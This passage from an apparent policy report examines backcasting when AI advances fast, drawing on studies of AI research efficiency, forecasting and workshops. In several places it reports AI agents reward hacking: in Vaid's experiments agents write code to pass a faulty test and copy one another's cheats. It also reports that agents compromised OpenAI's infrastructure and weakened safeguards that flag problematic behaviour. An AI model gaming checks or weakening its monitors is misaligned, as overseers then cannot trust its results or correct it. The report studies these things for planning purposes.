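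The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts. The efficiency of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has since doubled about every three months.

Skill at choosing experiments matters in the feedback model because computing power for experiments is one of the main limits. An AI that gets the same result from half the experiments has in effect doubled *E*. If this skill improved in step with AI's other abilities, *r* would be above 1 even if each doubling were up to twice as hard as the last. In what they call a naive extrapolation, Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, and the chance that improvements in this skill alone would set off runaway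 progress rose from 51% to 88%.

Their other results are less dramatic. When they ignored computing time and compared only final scores, the models' results doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. The same models on the same problems therefore seem to have *r* above 1 by one measure and equal to 1 by the other. None of the 540 model solutions they checked contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did the experts' solutions. Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was noise, while the strongest experts did so from the start.

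The problems were also easier to judge than most research, because each came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of them, the models' efficiency fell by about half, although with so few problems this could be chance. And nobody had to decide which problems were worth solving. AI can therefore already speed up research where someone has set a clear goal, but there is much less evidence that it could run the whole process.

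### Meeting the measure and missing its purpose

The numerical targets in a backcast create a risk when AI agents do the work. Suppose a housing plan requires an approved insulation design for every old home by 2029. AI agents draw up the designs, and a computer program approves those that pass its tests. If the agents find a way to pass the tests with designs that would not keep a house warm, the plan will still appear to be on schedule.

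AI researchers call this "reward hacking", which means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how it spreads between agents, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty and rejected correct code. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the faulty test, and Vaid counted any agent that did so as cheating.

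Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could open a shared record of its teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Rejecting the cheats did not work very well as a safeguard. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat, even though the cheat they saw was nearly always marked as rejected. A cheat in the record shows agents a method that works and suggests that the method is allowed. A rejection removes that suggestion, but agents can still see the method and that it works.

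Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. In the first round after the cheat appeared, 11% of agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the figure was 12%. Warnings helped much less once the system had accepted a cheat. In one team experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, compared with 20% when it had no label.

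These experiments probably exaggerate how often agents would cheat in ordinary work. Every problem had a test that no honest solution could pass, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Most of the results also come from one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. None of the agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem.

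Planners sometimes set checks that honest work cannot pass, usually by accident. For example, a deadline may be too short or a form may not fit the case. A human official faced with such a check will often call someone to complain. In Vaid's experiments, whether an agent complained or cheated depended largely on which model it was and what it had seen others do. A faulty check is therefore more dangerous when agents can see each other's accepted work, and catching the cheats afterwards only partly repairs the damage.

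Agents have already disrupted their own developer's plans. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a system it used for training and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI also reported in October that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

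### When agents react to the plan

An AI agent can follow every rule and still defeat a plan, because most agents will work for households, companies and other governments rather than the planner, and each will do its best for its own client.

Suppose a city has 40,000 electric cars, and each needs two hours of charging a day at 7 kilowatts. Drivers plug them in at different times over seven evening hours, so about 11,400 charge at once and draw 80 megawatts. Other uses take 120 megawatts, which makes a peak of 200. The grid operator wants the peak below 170 by 2030 to avoid building a new power line.

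Working backwards, the operator sees that the cars have to charge at night, when other uses take only 70 megawatts. It therefore offers a cheap rate from midnight to 6 am. If charging spreads evenly over those six hours, the cars will draw 93 megawatts and the peak will be 163, so the plan seems to work.

By 2030, however, an AI agent manages each car. Every cheap hour costs the same, and a driver might need the car early, so each agent starts charging at midnight. Together, the 40,000 cars draw 280 megawatts, and the peak rises to 350. No agent has cheated or malfunctioned. The operator was right that charging had to move out of the evening, but the step it took raised the peak by 75%.

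Working backwards can show that the end state requires a certain step, but not that the step will lead to the end state, which also depends on how everyone responds.

Simple timers could cause the same surge, and the operator could prevent it by giving each car its own starting time. Agents that respond to a step before it happens are harder to deal with. Suppose the operator announces in 2027 that, from 2029, each household may buy cheap electricity up to 80% of the amount it used in 2028. Few people would read the announcement closely, but an agent could do so for every household and would find that using more in 2028 brings a bigger allowance. If every household used 25% more that year, each allowance would equal the household's original consumption, and the operator would have caused a year of higher demand without achieving any cut. The Dutch researchers avoided this particular problem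 by giving every resident the same carbon budget.

Vaid's experiments include a small example of agents responding to a description of the rules, and a published plan contains many such descriptions. When the instructions included a sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents cheated, even with no teammate's work to copy. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 did.

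### How AI agents differ from companies

Professional backcasters might find this familiar. Companies have always looked for the cheapest way to comply, and the Dutch permit scheme relied on people acting in their own interest. Companies also cheat. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised official tests and kept nitrogen oxide emissions low only during them, so the cars passed without delivering the low emissions on the road that the tests were meant to ensure.

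People also work around restrictions without cheating. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened security for its new Astra class of models. In the training work OpenAI analysed, its researchers used 59% less computing power for Astra over the next week, but they used more for other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. The restriction may well have made Astra safer, but anyone counting on it to reduce total computing use would have got only about 15% of the reduction they expected.

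So the objection is largely right that AI agents add no kind of failure that is wholly new to planners. But four differences make the usual remedies less reliable.

Speed is the easiest difference to see. Regulators took years to discover that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests, but they could still act before most of the world's cars had changed. AI agents could respond to a new rule on the day a government publishes it, and to each correction just as quickly.

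The number of agents matters less than it may seem, because governments already manage groups too large to negotiate with. A government can negotiate with a dozen car makers but not with millions of drivers or agents, and it manages drivers with prices and general rules. Most agents also run on models from a small number of developers, whom a government can regulate directly.

Those shared models create a different problem, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 inspectors each have a 5% chance of misreading a new rule. If they work independently, the chance that 20 or more will get it wrong is less than one in a million. If they are all copies of one AI model that reads the rule the same way every time, there is a 5% chance that all 100 will get it wrong. Real copies vary more. In Vaid's experiments, agents running on the same model often behaved differently but still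 shared strong tendencies. Copying can also help, because a developer can correct a fault in every copy, which no government can do with its human inspectors.

The most serious difference is probably the uncertainty about AI agents' goals. A planner can usually predict roughly how a company will respond to a tax, because the company wants to make money. The planner can also fine the company if it breaks the law. A fine won't affect an AI agent's behavior unless someone has trained or instructed it to take fines into account. The planner can still fine the agent's owner, but the owner may not know what the agent did.

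It is also hard to learn what an agent will do by watching it. The model in Vaid's main experiments rarely cheated alone but nearly always cheated after seeing an accepted cheat. Planners can't simply rely on choosing a trustworthy developer either. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's tests, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Developers replace their models several times a year, so the agents that carry out a measure may not be the ones the planner carefully tested.

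## Planning with the help of AI

AI systems can help write a plan as well as carry it out. Much of a backcast is reading, drafting, estimating and checking. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do these tasks quickly and cheaply. Researchers have tried them at almost every step, though mostly in scenario planning, where a group compares several possible futures without having to choose one as its goal.

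### What AI can do at each step

A backcast begins with a description of the end state. In *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, Persson, Amann and colleagues asked ten managers of a Swedish municipal energy and environmental company to imagine recycling in 2045. Working in two groups, the managers chose a direction for each of several trends, such as whether energy would be cheap or scarce. A facilitator passed the choices to ChatGPT, which drafted a scenario for each group while the managers listened to a presentation. One draft described as an improvement something that some managers considered harmful. They noticed and discussed it, but a busier group might have adopted the judgement along with the text.

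Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, used a language model for every expert judgement in a study of Germany's energy system to 2050. A single model played five experts and was instructed to argue and not to agree too quickly. This panel picked 15 factors, such as public acceptance and grid development, and gave each three possible states, such as low, medium and high. A second simulated panel chose a pathway, and a third turned it into inputs for energy models, including carbon prices and technology costs. Many of these inputs are outside conditions in Robinson's procedure.

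To check for contradictions, Ross and Ross used an established method called cross-impact balance. The panel scores how strongly each state of one factor supports or hinders each state of another, from −3 to +3. In a given scenario, state *l* of factor *j* has the total score

θⱼ(*l*) = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ(*z*ᵢ, *l*)

where *z*ᵢ is the state of factor *i*, *C*ᵢⱼ is the panel's score for its influence on factor *j*, and the sum runs over all the other factors. The scenario is consistent if every factor is in its highest-scoring state.

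For example, suppose slow permitting adds 2 to the score for slow grid construction and subtracts 2 from the score for fast construction, while high public acceptance subtracts 1 from the slow score and adds 1 to the fast score. Slow construction then scores 1 and fast construction scores −1, so a scenario with slow permitting, high acceptance and fast construction is inconsistent because it includes the lower-scoring option.

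With 15 factors of three states each, a panel has to supply 1,890 scores. At one minute per score, people would need more than 31 hours. The simulated panels recorded their reasoning as they went, and the transcripts run to more than 250,000 words.

A consistent scenario can still be wrong, because the method tests only whether the states fit the panel's scores. A model that plays all five experts may make the same mistake in every role, and Ross and Ross report no comparison with a human panel. They acknowledge that their method models only disturbances around a stable pattern, not sudden breaks. A planner who expects transformative AI would probably want to examine such breaks first.

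Pathways can also contradict themselves over time. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) gives the example of an oil embargo by a group of producers. The group may be united when it imposes the embargo but split up later, while the pathway still has the embargo in force. The paper's software lets an analyst state once that an embargo requires a united group, and then rejects any sequence of events that breaks this rule at any point. A health ministry could add a rule that no hospital may depend on an AI system while nobody is available to audit it.

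Polyscene is a conventional planning program, not a language model. It starts from the present and finds every outcome that a limited number of events can produce. In one test, Abdelwahed and colleagues gave it the relations between six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowed five events. Its scenarios included wars between five of the 15 possible pairs of countries. Those five included all three pairs that were at war by the start of 2026, which would happen about 2% of the time if the five were picked at random. But the researchers built the model after those wars had started, so hindsight may have influenced which countries and events they included.

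The program is the opposite of a backcast because the researchers deliberately removed its goal. Planning software normally searches for a sequence that ends in a chosen state, so a backcaster could easily restore the goal and let a language model draft the events. This division of labour makes sense because, as Abdelwahed and colleagues note, scenarios written by language models read smoothly but are often inconsistent. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) similarly recommends using language models as aids rather than stand-alone planners, because they are unreliable over long plans. In its tests, a language model turned descriptions of a planning problem into working code after a few rounds of human correction.

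AI saves the most time in revision. A human workshop is too expensive to repeat whenever conditions change, but an analyst can rerun Polyscene at will. Ross and Ross say their method can produce a new set of scenarios in days instead of months.

People still supplied the goal. Ross and Ross instructed the simulated stakeholders to prefer pathways that reach net zero by 2050. In the pathway the stakeholders picked, climate policy becomes stringent only in 2045, the year by which Germany aims to reach net zero. The simulation set this timing by a random draw, and none of the experts had argued for it. Someone who read only the final narrative might well mistake the timing for expert advice.

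### Workshops with and without AI

*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports one of the few controlled comparisons of teams with and without AI help. The researchers shortlisted backcasting but tested two other foresight methods. In ten workshops, 54 people listed the benefits and risks of an AI product and proposed remedies for the risks. Some teams considered a chatbot companion and others a system that allocates kidneys for transplant. About half the teams could ask an AI tool for hints, more ideas, real incidents or help with sorting. Outside raters then scored the ideas, and participants answered questions about their own views. All scores in the table are out of 5.

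| Measure | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility of the risks | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Effectiveness of the remedies | 3.67 | 3.40 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Participants' confidence in assessing risks | 3.80 | 3.03 | 1.77 | 2.00 |
| Participants' comfort in using or recommending the product | 2.74 | 1.97 | 2.58 | 2.63 |

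For the chatbot, teams with AI produced 48% more ideas, and the raters scored their ideas higher on most measures, though not on creativity. For the kidney system, teams with AI proposed somewhat better remedies, but most other differences were too small to be reliable. The raters worked in law or AI engineering, so they may have been poor judges of ideas about transplants.

Govers and colleagues also observed that people more often thought of systemic and long-term risks, while the risks the AI tool generated were mostly about what the AI product itself might do wrong. That is a drawback for backcasting, which deals mainly with slow changes in whole systems. Teams tended to use the tool when they were stuck or short of time, and one participant said the group was then "less critical of what the tool said".

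How people use the AI seems to matter as well. Cristofaro et al. (2026) had 252 professionals evaluate product ideas with no, moderate or high use of generative AI. Moderate use did most to turn foresight into innovative behaviour, apparently because people stayed mentally engaged. *Envisioning the Future Using Generative AI* (Zoccarato, Toletti and Lettieri, 2025) describes three ways of using ChatGPT for foresight: handing over the whole task, expanding on existing beliefs, and working back and forth with it. Expanding on existing beliefs is probably the worst way to choose an end state, since the group would get a longer version of the future it already had in mind.

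The Swedish managers who answered the survey tended to agree that creating scenarios had made them feel they owned the results, which may help a plan survive. But only six of the ten answered, and the study had no comparison group.

### AI forecasts in 2026

Forecasting offers much better evidence than workshops do, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. In spring 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a tournament in which 173 AI forecasting bots answered 297 questions about the following months, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and the ten best bots' forecasts into another. The bot team lost by 1.25 points per question, with a confidence interval from a loss of 4.87 to a win of 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025,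 the bots had lost by 20 points.

The spring gap was too small to show that the professionals were better. They outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar result on a separate set of questions. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals still scored higher than every individual bot.

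AI has far outperformed ordinary managers in at least one business task. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested AI models, 346 managers and three trained investors on predicting which of 30 technology projects would raise more money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter while fundraising was still under way. Each AI model compared every project with every other in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked about 79% of the pairs correctly, compared with roughly 60% for the best human forecaster. Combining people with AI did not beat the best model on its own.

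A planner could use such forecasts for outside conditions over the next year or so, such as fuel prices, election results or a supplier's output. But Metaculus tells its bots to give extra weight to the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for a question that resolves in three months. A planner who reused these instructions for a 20-year backcast would build the assumption of slow change into the plan, and few readers would see the sentence it came from.

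### Why good forecasts do not make a good plan

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains the Brier score, a common way to score forecasts. The score is (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Nobody can calculate the score until the outcome is known, so the tournaments use questions that resolve within months. The tournaments therefore provide almost no evidence about how well AI systems can forecast 2040.

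Errors also add up over a long plan. The best model was right 79% of the time on Kickstarter. A planner who made ten independent choices at that rate would get all ten right only 9% of the time. Planners can correct some mistakes along the way, but not all of them.

Many of a backcaster's questions never resolve. If a government builds a power line, it will find out whether demand met the forecast, but not what companies would have done without the line. To choose between two pathways, it needs forecasts for both, but it can only score the forecasts for the pathway it takes. The forecasts must also be consistent with each other. According to Lee and colleagues, the probabilities that language models give for a candidate losing by April and losing after April often don't add up to 100% when they should. Newer models may do better, but a pathway contains many more than two linked probabilities.

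Forecasts help even less with choosing a goal. The Kickstarter models predicted which projects would raise the most money, but they didn't assess whether the products would be worth having. An AI adviser might correctly forecast that a city has a 90% chance of cutting traffic by 10% and a 20% chance of halving it, but the city would still have to decide how much more it values the larger cut.

Pérez-Ortiz (2024) points out in *From Prediction to Foresight* that a forecast can also help bring about the future it describes. If a respected AI forecaster gives a climate target little chance of being met, companies may stop investing in it, making it harder to reach. Backcasters should worry about this more than most, because they often choose goals that go against the trend.

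The tournaments also did not require new ideas, which a good end state often needs. Persson and colleagues, who worked with the now outdated ChatGPT 3.5, question whether a model that combines existing sources can produce anything truly novel. They add that this may matter less to people new to foresight, who can learn from any future that differs enough from what they expect. But an end state that only recombined old ideas would lose one of backcasting's main advantages, which is freeing people from current trends.

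### When a plan changes every week

If revision is fast and inexpensive, a planner can have a new pathway the week after AI capabilities double or a government falls. This seems to solve many of backcasting's problems with rapid change. But a published plan also lets people who never meet prepare for the same thing. For example, a transformer factory expands because the grid operator plans to buy from it in two years, and the operator relies on a city's plan to approve the power line's route. A plan that changes every week can't coordinate them, even if each new version is better than the last.

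Some of the changes to the plan will not be improvements. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025), which replaced a panel of human forecasters with language models, reports that the results were sensitive to initial conditions. Suppose this sensitivity alone gives each rerun a 2% chance of moving a given date. Over 18 months, the date has a 79% chance of moving at least once if the plan is rerun weekly, but only 11% if it is rerun quarterly. A supplier who needs 18 months to prepare would be wise to ignore the weekly plan but could probably rely on the quarterly one.

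People who learn that dates usually move also have less reason to take the next one seriously, as with the delayed deadlines in the EU's AI Act. A planner can avoid most of this by rerunning the analysis often but changing the published plan only when the reason justifies the disruption. Planners have to exercise this restraint themselves once the effort of analysis no longer limits how often plans change.

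### When the adviser shapes the goal

An AI adviser could also change what a planner wants. One participant in Govers and colleagues' workshops said that the AI tool "can influence us" and was unsure whether that was for the better. Those workshops were short, but a planner may discuss the same subject with an AI adviser every day for months, and one minister's change of mind can alter a whole national plan.

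An adviser can influence a goal without arguing for anything. In the workshops on the chatbot companion, participants who had used AI were more comfortable using the companion themselves or recommending it to friends and family, even though part of their task was to look for its risks. They may have been responding reasonably to better remedies, and the same difference did not appear with the kidney system. But the AI tool had also suggested fewer of the systemic, long-term risks that might have put them off. A government that asked an AI adviser how much of its work to hand over to AI could be influenced in the same way, and officials would struggle to tell whether they had learned something or had only seen fewer objections.

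The problem gets worse if the AI giving advice also evaluates the options. In the German study, the same model proposed the factors, scored the pathways, picked one and checked the numbers. If a citizens' group had submitted a pathway, the model would have scored it using the same assumptions that shaped the competing pathways. Planners can reduce this risk by having people write down their own goals before consulting the AI and judge the final options themselves. Many of Govers and colleagues' participants wanted to come up with their own ideas first.

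Agreement between planners may also be weaker evidence than it used to be that a goal suits them all. If three governments consult the same model and arrive at similar end states, the similarity may only reflect the model's tendencies. Persson and colleagues cite research suggesting that widespread use of language models could make people's thinking more alike.

### Waiting for better advice

If AI advice improves every few months, a planner may do better to postpone a decision than to make it with today's tools. Suppose deciding now is worth *V*. Better advice arrives with probability *a* and adds *G* to the value of the decision, while the delay costs *D*. There is also a chance *c* that the decision closes first, in which case the planner gets nothing. Waiting is then worth (1 − *c*)(*V* + *aG*) − *D*, which is more than *V* when

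*c* < (*aG* − *D*) / (*V* + *aG*)

Suppose a decision is worth 10 if made now, and waiting subtracts 0.5 but brings a 50% chance of better advice that would add 4. The planner should wait only if the risk of losing the chance to decide is below 12.5%. If the better advice were certain to arrive, the limit would be 25%.

A planner who repeats this calculation every year can go badly wrong, because better advice always seems to be a year away. With a 10% yearly chance of losing the opportunity to decide, waiting comes out ahead each time, but the chance of having lost the opportunity after five years is 41%. A planner who waits forever gets nothing, so it makes sense to set a final date in advance.

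Some AI strategy researchers apply the same reasoning to their own field. They expect AI to multiply the capacity for strategic research a hundredfold, perhaps in about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years. Most of today's writing on questions that can wait would then hardly matter. They would postpone much of the work on space governance, deals with AI systems and the alignment of superintelligent AI, and concentrate on decisions that people have to make before the extra capacity arrives, such as how to adapt political checks and balances and which uses of AI to speed up.

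They are also sceptical about working backwards from the distant future, because it will be so different from the present and so many routes could lead to it. They would rather work out what a good position would be at the end of the early period and aim for that. This is still backcasting, but with a much closer end state.

One reply is that the prospect of AI doing the work later does reduce the value of doing it now, but by less than the argument implies. Work done on a question now keeps about half its expected value if there is a 50% chance that AI will later do that work, and a tenth if the chance is 90%. Some questions matter more than twice as much as others, so a 50% chance will often leave the order of priorities unchanged. Under the common assumption that each doubling of effort on a question brings the same benefit, a question with a 50% chance of later AI work should get half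 as much effort as an equally important one with no such prospect.

The two sides also disagree about how high that chance can be. Critics think it will rarely exceed 90%, because people outside the leading companies may have no access to the best systems, the answers may be needed earlier than expected, and AI may become good at engineering long before it becomes good at strategy. Defenders think 90% is a safe estimate for some questions, much as people before the industrial revolution could have expected a lot more thought about space travel before anyone reached the moon.

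Another reply to the suggestion that planners wait for better advice from AI is that some work is harder to speed up. Strategic research is almost entirely thinking, which AI could speed up enormously, but equipment to detect new diseases has to be built and installed, and political coalitions take time to form. Most steps in a typical backcast are like these last two. A planner who postpones them until better advice arrives may then learn which ones should have started three years earlier. Counting back from the end state is a good way to find these steps because it shows the latest date on which each can start, and so the deadline for deciding on it. In the Dutch study, decisions on land use had the earliest deadlines, and better advice in 2015 would have come too late for them.

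It can also be worth doing some work now on a question that can wait. People who have tried to answer a question themselves are better at recognising a good answer, just as managers find it easier to hire for a job they know how to do. This early work matters more if later advisers are more persuasive as well as better informed, because a planner who has never thought about the goal will have little to compare their advice with.

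## What backcasts of AI futures have assumed in practice

Anyone backcasting about AI has to choose how far ahead to look, what to treat as slow to change, who will carry out the pathway, and whether AI systems will act in it or only advise. Organisers seldom state all of these choices, but a reader can usually infer them from the scenarios they provide and the questions they ask.

### The RAND workshop

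In June 2024, the research organisation RAND and the Long Run Institute, which promotes the use of history in decision-making, brought 12 people together in Washington for a day of backcasting. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the participants as business leaders, financiers, technologists, policy experts, government staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already had some connection with one of the organisers.

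RAND had earlier used backcasting to plan how to end road deaths in the United States, with participants already committed to that goal. There was no such agreement about AI, and one day was too short to reach it, so the organisers supplied two end states. In both, AI has helped people flourish by 2045.

The organisers adapted the first scenario, *Rising Choir*, from a winning entry in a competition held by Existential Hope, a project of the Foresight Institute. In it, an AI tool gathers the opinions of billions of people and lets them decide on anything from a local drinking fountain to an international treaty. Humanoid robots, two for every person, do more than 95% of daily tasks, and the world economy is 20 times larger. RAND staff wrote the second scenario, *The Singularis*, in which ordinary people live alongside people who have enhanced themselves with AI. AI systems allocate resources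 and assign tasks, and people work ten hours a week. The organisers edited one scenario with help from ChatGPT and the other with Claude, so AI already had a small advisory role.

The participants split into two groups, one for each scenario. Each group imagined that it had written a bestseller in 2045 about how AI had made the world a better place, to most people's surprise. The groups had an hour to work out what happened between 2025 and 2030, how later events unfolded, and which surprises helped or got in the way. A journalist then interviewed a spokesperson from each group as if the book had just come out. Over lunch, the institute's staff presented three historical cases, and the groups spent the afternoon revising their pathways.

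*The Singularis* group produced the clearest pathway. Patients with chronic diseases or disabilities ask for AI-based treatments, regulators approve them, and the treatments gradually give people abilities that nobody had before. The group then asked who would decide which enhancements to allow, and what to do about ones that made people better criminals. This pathway at least shows who has to act. It depends on medical regulation, so its pace suits a 20-year horizon much better than a three-year one.

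The *Rising Choir* group spent most of the morning questioning its scenario. It doubted that a decentralised opinion tool would give proper weight to expert knowledge, or that countries with different rules on data and speech would all use it. It also doubted the twentyfold growth, because new technology has not always raised productivity.

That last doubt deserved more time. The world economy would have to grow by about 16% a year to become twenty times larger between 2025 and 2045. At 3% a year, this would take a century. The robots raise a similar difficulty. If the world has 9.5 billion people in 2045, it will need 19 billion robots. Building them evenly over the ten years before 2045 would mean making 1.9 billion a year, roughly 20 times the number of cars and trucks the world makes now. The Dutch transport researchers would have worked back from that figure to the year the first factories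 had to open. A group with an hour and a two-page scenario could hardly do so, and Lempert and colleagues recommend more detailed scenarios with supporting data.

*Rising Choir* also stipulates that AI "has not evolved into AGI", because of regulation and limits on its development. Under this assumption, people stay in charge of the pathway and technology remains a tool. But holding AI below that level for 20 years would be a huge political achievement, probably harder than building the opinion tool. The published summary of the group's discussion doesn't mention anyone asking who imposed the limit, when, or how it held. The scenario included the limit in its description of the end state, so the participants had no particular reason to question it.

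### What history added

The organisers included history because they feared that AI might bring changes so great that, as Lempert and colleagues write, "one's imagination might have trouble encompassing them". People who see how different the past was from the present may find it easier to believe that the future will be different too. History can also keep speculation realistic. The three cases covered machines that displaced workers, the spread of electricity and other widely used technologies, and the monopolies of the late 19th and early 20th centuries.

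The discussion broadened after lunch. The *Rising Choir* group moved on from the faults of its scenario to whether institutions built for the 20th century could survive, and whether people might govern some shared resources across borders without a central state. *The Singularis* group turned to regulation and investment. Lempert and colleagues think the historical cases contributed to this shift, but they did not formally evaluate the workshop. By the afternoon, the participants had also practised for a morning and heard the other group's interview, and either could have had the same effect. The organisers suggest surveying future participants before and after the workshop, and comparing workshops with and without the historical material.

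The historical cases may have narrowed the discussion. According to the case on electricity, such technologies change an economy in stages because people need time to adopt and refine them. That afternoon, the *Rising Choir* group concluded that AI would be less transformative than some expect and "will certainly not be a technological singularity", meaning a point at which technology escapes human control and keeps improving itself. The proceedings don't show whether the cases led the group to this view, but every technology in them took decades to spread, and none could do research. Using such examples to broaden people's thinking may also lead them to expect slow change.

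The organisers chose to leave out doomsday scenarios and the existential risks of AGI. That was reasonable for a day about hopeful futures, but it meant that nobody had to plan for a sudden break.

The workshop had no planner in the usual sense. An author looking back from 2045 can write that "society adopted" a rule without saying who proposed it. The participants directed most of their policy suggestions at governments, asking them to regulate more flexibly, watch for monopolies and cooperate internationally. But they also thought governments lacked the expertise for this, since many leading researchers had moved to industry and officials had few sources of advanced technical advice outside the large technology companies. If they were right, the governments they expected to steer the pathway were already losing the power to do so.

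### Two speeds for Europe

CEPS, a think tank in Brussels, also chose 2045 but allowed for two paces of AI progress. *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-day exercise with 21 experts. The organisers posed four questions with two possible answers each. Would countries coordinate their AI rules or go separate ways? Would companies or governments lead research? Would AI capabilities grow exponentially, or logarithmically, so that each gain took longer than the last? And would AI replace workers or assist them?

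These answers allow 16 combinations. After a day of developing the scenarios and checking one another's logic, the experts voted on which global and workplace conditions were likely to occur together. The organisers then picked two futures. In the faster one, countries coordinate, companies lead, and AI improves exponentially and automates much work. In the slower one, the world is fragmented, governments lead, and AI mostly assists people.

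On the second day, the experts worked back from these futures to the policies that Europe would need. They "were not working with a desired future", as Aires Gomes and colleagues acknowledge, and found it hard to think of ways to strengthen European AI in, for example, a world of protectionist trade blocs. In a classic backcast, the analyst may revise the outside conditions if the end state proves unattainable, but this exercise fixed the outside conditions of 2045 and aimed only for Europe to do well within them. The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* likewise presents two AI scenarios without prescribing one preferred outcome.

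This approach helps a planner find measures that are useful at either speed. For Europe, these were better public procurement, a say for workers, and policies that change with the evidence. Aires Gomes and colleagues conclude that Europe's competitiveness will depend more on the capacity of its institutions than on how fast technology advances.

That conclusion is plausible for moderate speeds, but the exercise did not really test it at high ones. If AI capability doubled every six months until 2045, it would grow about a trillionfold. Yet the organisers asked both groups how Europe could attract and train AI talent and how it could ensure good jobs. In doing so, they assumed that people would still do much of the research in 2045 and that most adults would still work. The experts did at least disagree about the planner, the EU. Some feared it would be irrelevant by 2045, while others thought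 it might be a model for other states.

### Plan A: slowing AI to gain time

A planner could also treat the pace of AI as part of the plan rather than as an outside condition. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out "Plan A", in which governments delay superintelligence (AI that is smarter than people in every way) until 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without their intervention.

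The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", though it also predicts what would happen if governments adopted the plan it recommends. The group wrote it as a story because it believes most AI policy proposals fail a test it calls scenario scrutiny. The test is to describe in detail how a proposal would succeed, which often shows that it is less likely to work than it seemed or has worse side effects.

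Reading Plan A as a backcast is an interpretation. Its authors don't use the word, and the story runs forwards from the present, year by year. It does, however, have a desirable end state, a date and an ordered pathway. Its starting point would also be familiar to Robinson. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but speaks only for himself in *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), argues that nobody can regulate AI well without knowing what they are aiming for. Alexander's summary gives this outline:

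| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to avoid a race to superintelligence |
| Early 2030s | Both countries raise a shared limit on AI capability, at the same time and the same rate |
| 2033 | American citizens begin to receive a dividend worth $25,000 a year |
| Mid-2030s | Developers pause at AI systems about as able as the most gifted people |
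| Around 2040 | Governments give AI systems the final say over some powers, and superintelligence follows |

The agreement gives the plan its long horizon. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". From 2029, a planner would have 11 years before superintelligence instead of one. That is enough time for legislation and for most of the measures in the Dutch study, other than land use and the slowest vehicle fleets. The planner could again choose the horizon instead of having to estimate it from unstable forecasts.

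But the economy would change unusually fast during these 11 years. According to the AI Futures Project's economic model, world output grows roughly 200-fold in the 2030s, or about 70% a year. If a legislature spent five years preparing a measure, the economy would be 14 times larger when it finished. If the stock of equipment grew equally fast, the equipment in use at the start would make up only 18% of the total after three years, even if it had a 25-year life. Plan A therefore slows AI, but the economy would still change much faster than it did when planners developed backcasting.

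Fast growth could even undermine the agreement. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese one by 100%, so after ten years the ratio of American to Chinese output is about nine times what it was. The scenario's governments respond by confining AI-driven growth to special economic zones, which all sides inspect. Towns and landscapes outside the zones can then change more gradually, because the governments in Plan A have decided that they should.

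### A wise government by stipulation

In the scenario, the American government makes only good choices, "by narrative fiat" in Alexander's words, while China and everyone else behave as the scenario's writers think they really would. China accepts the agreement because it shares the fear of losing control and because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie.

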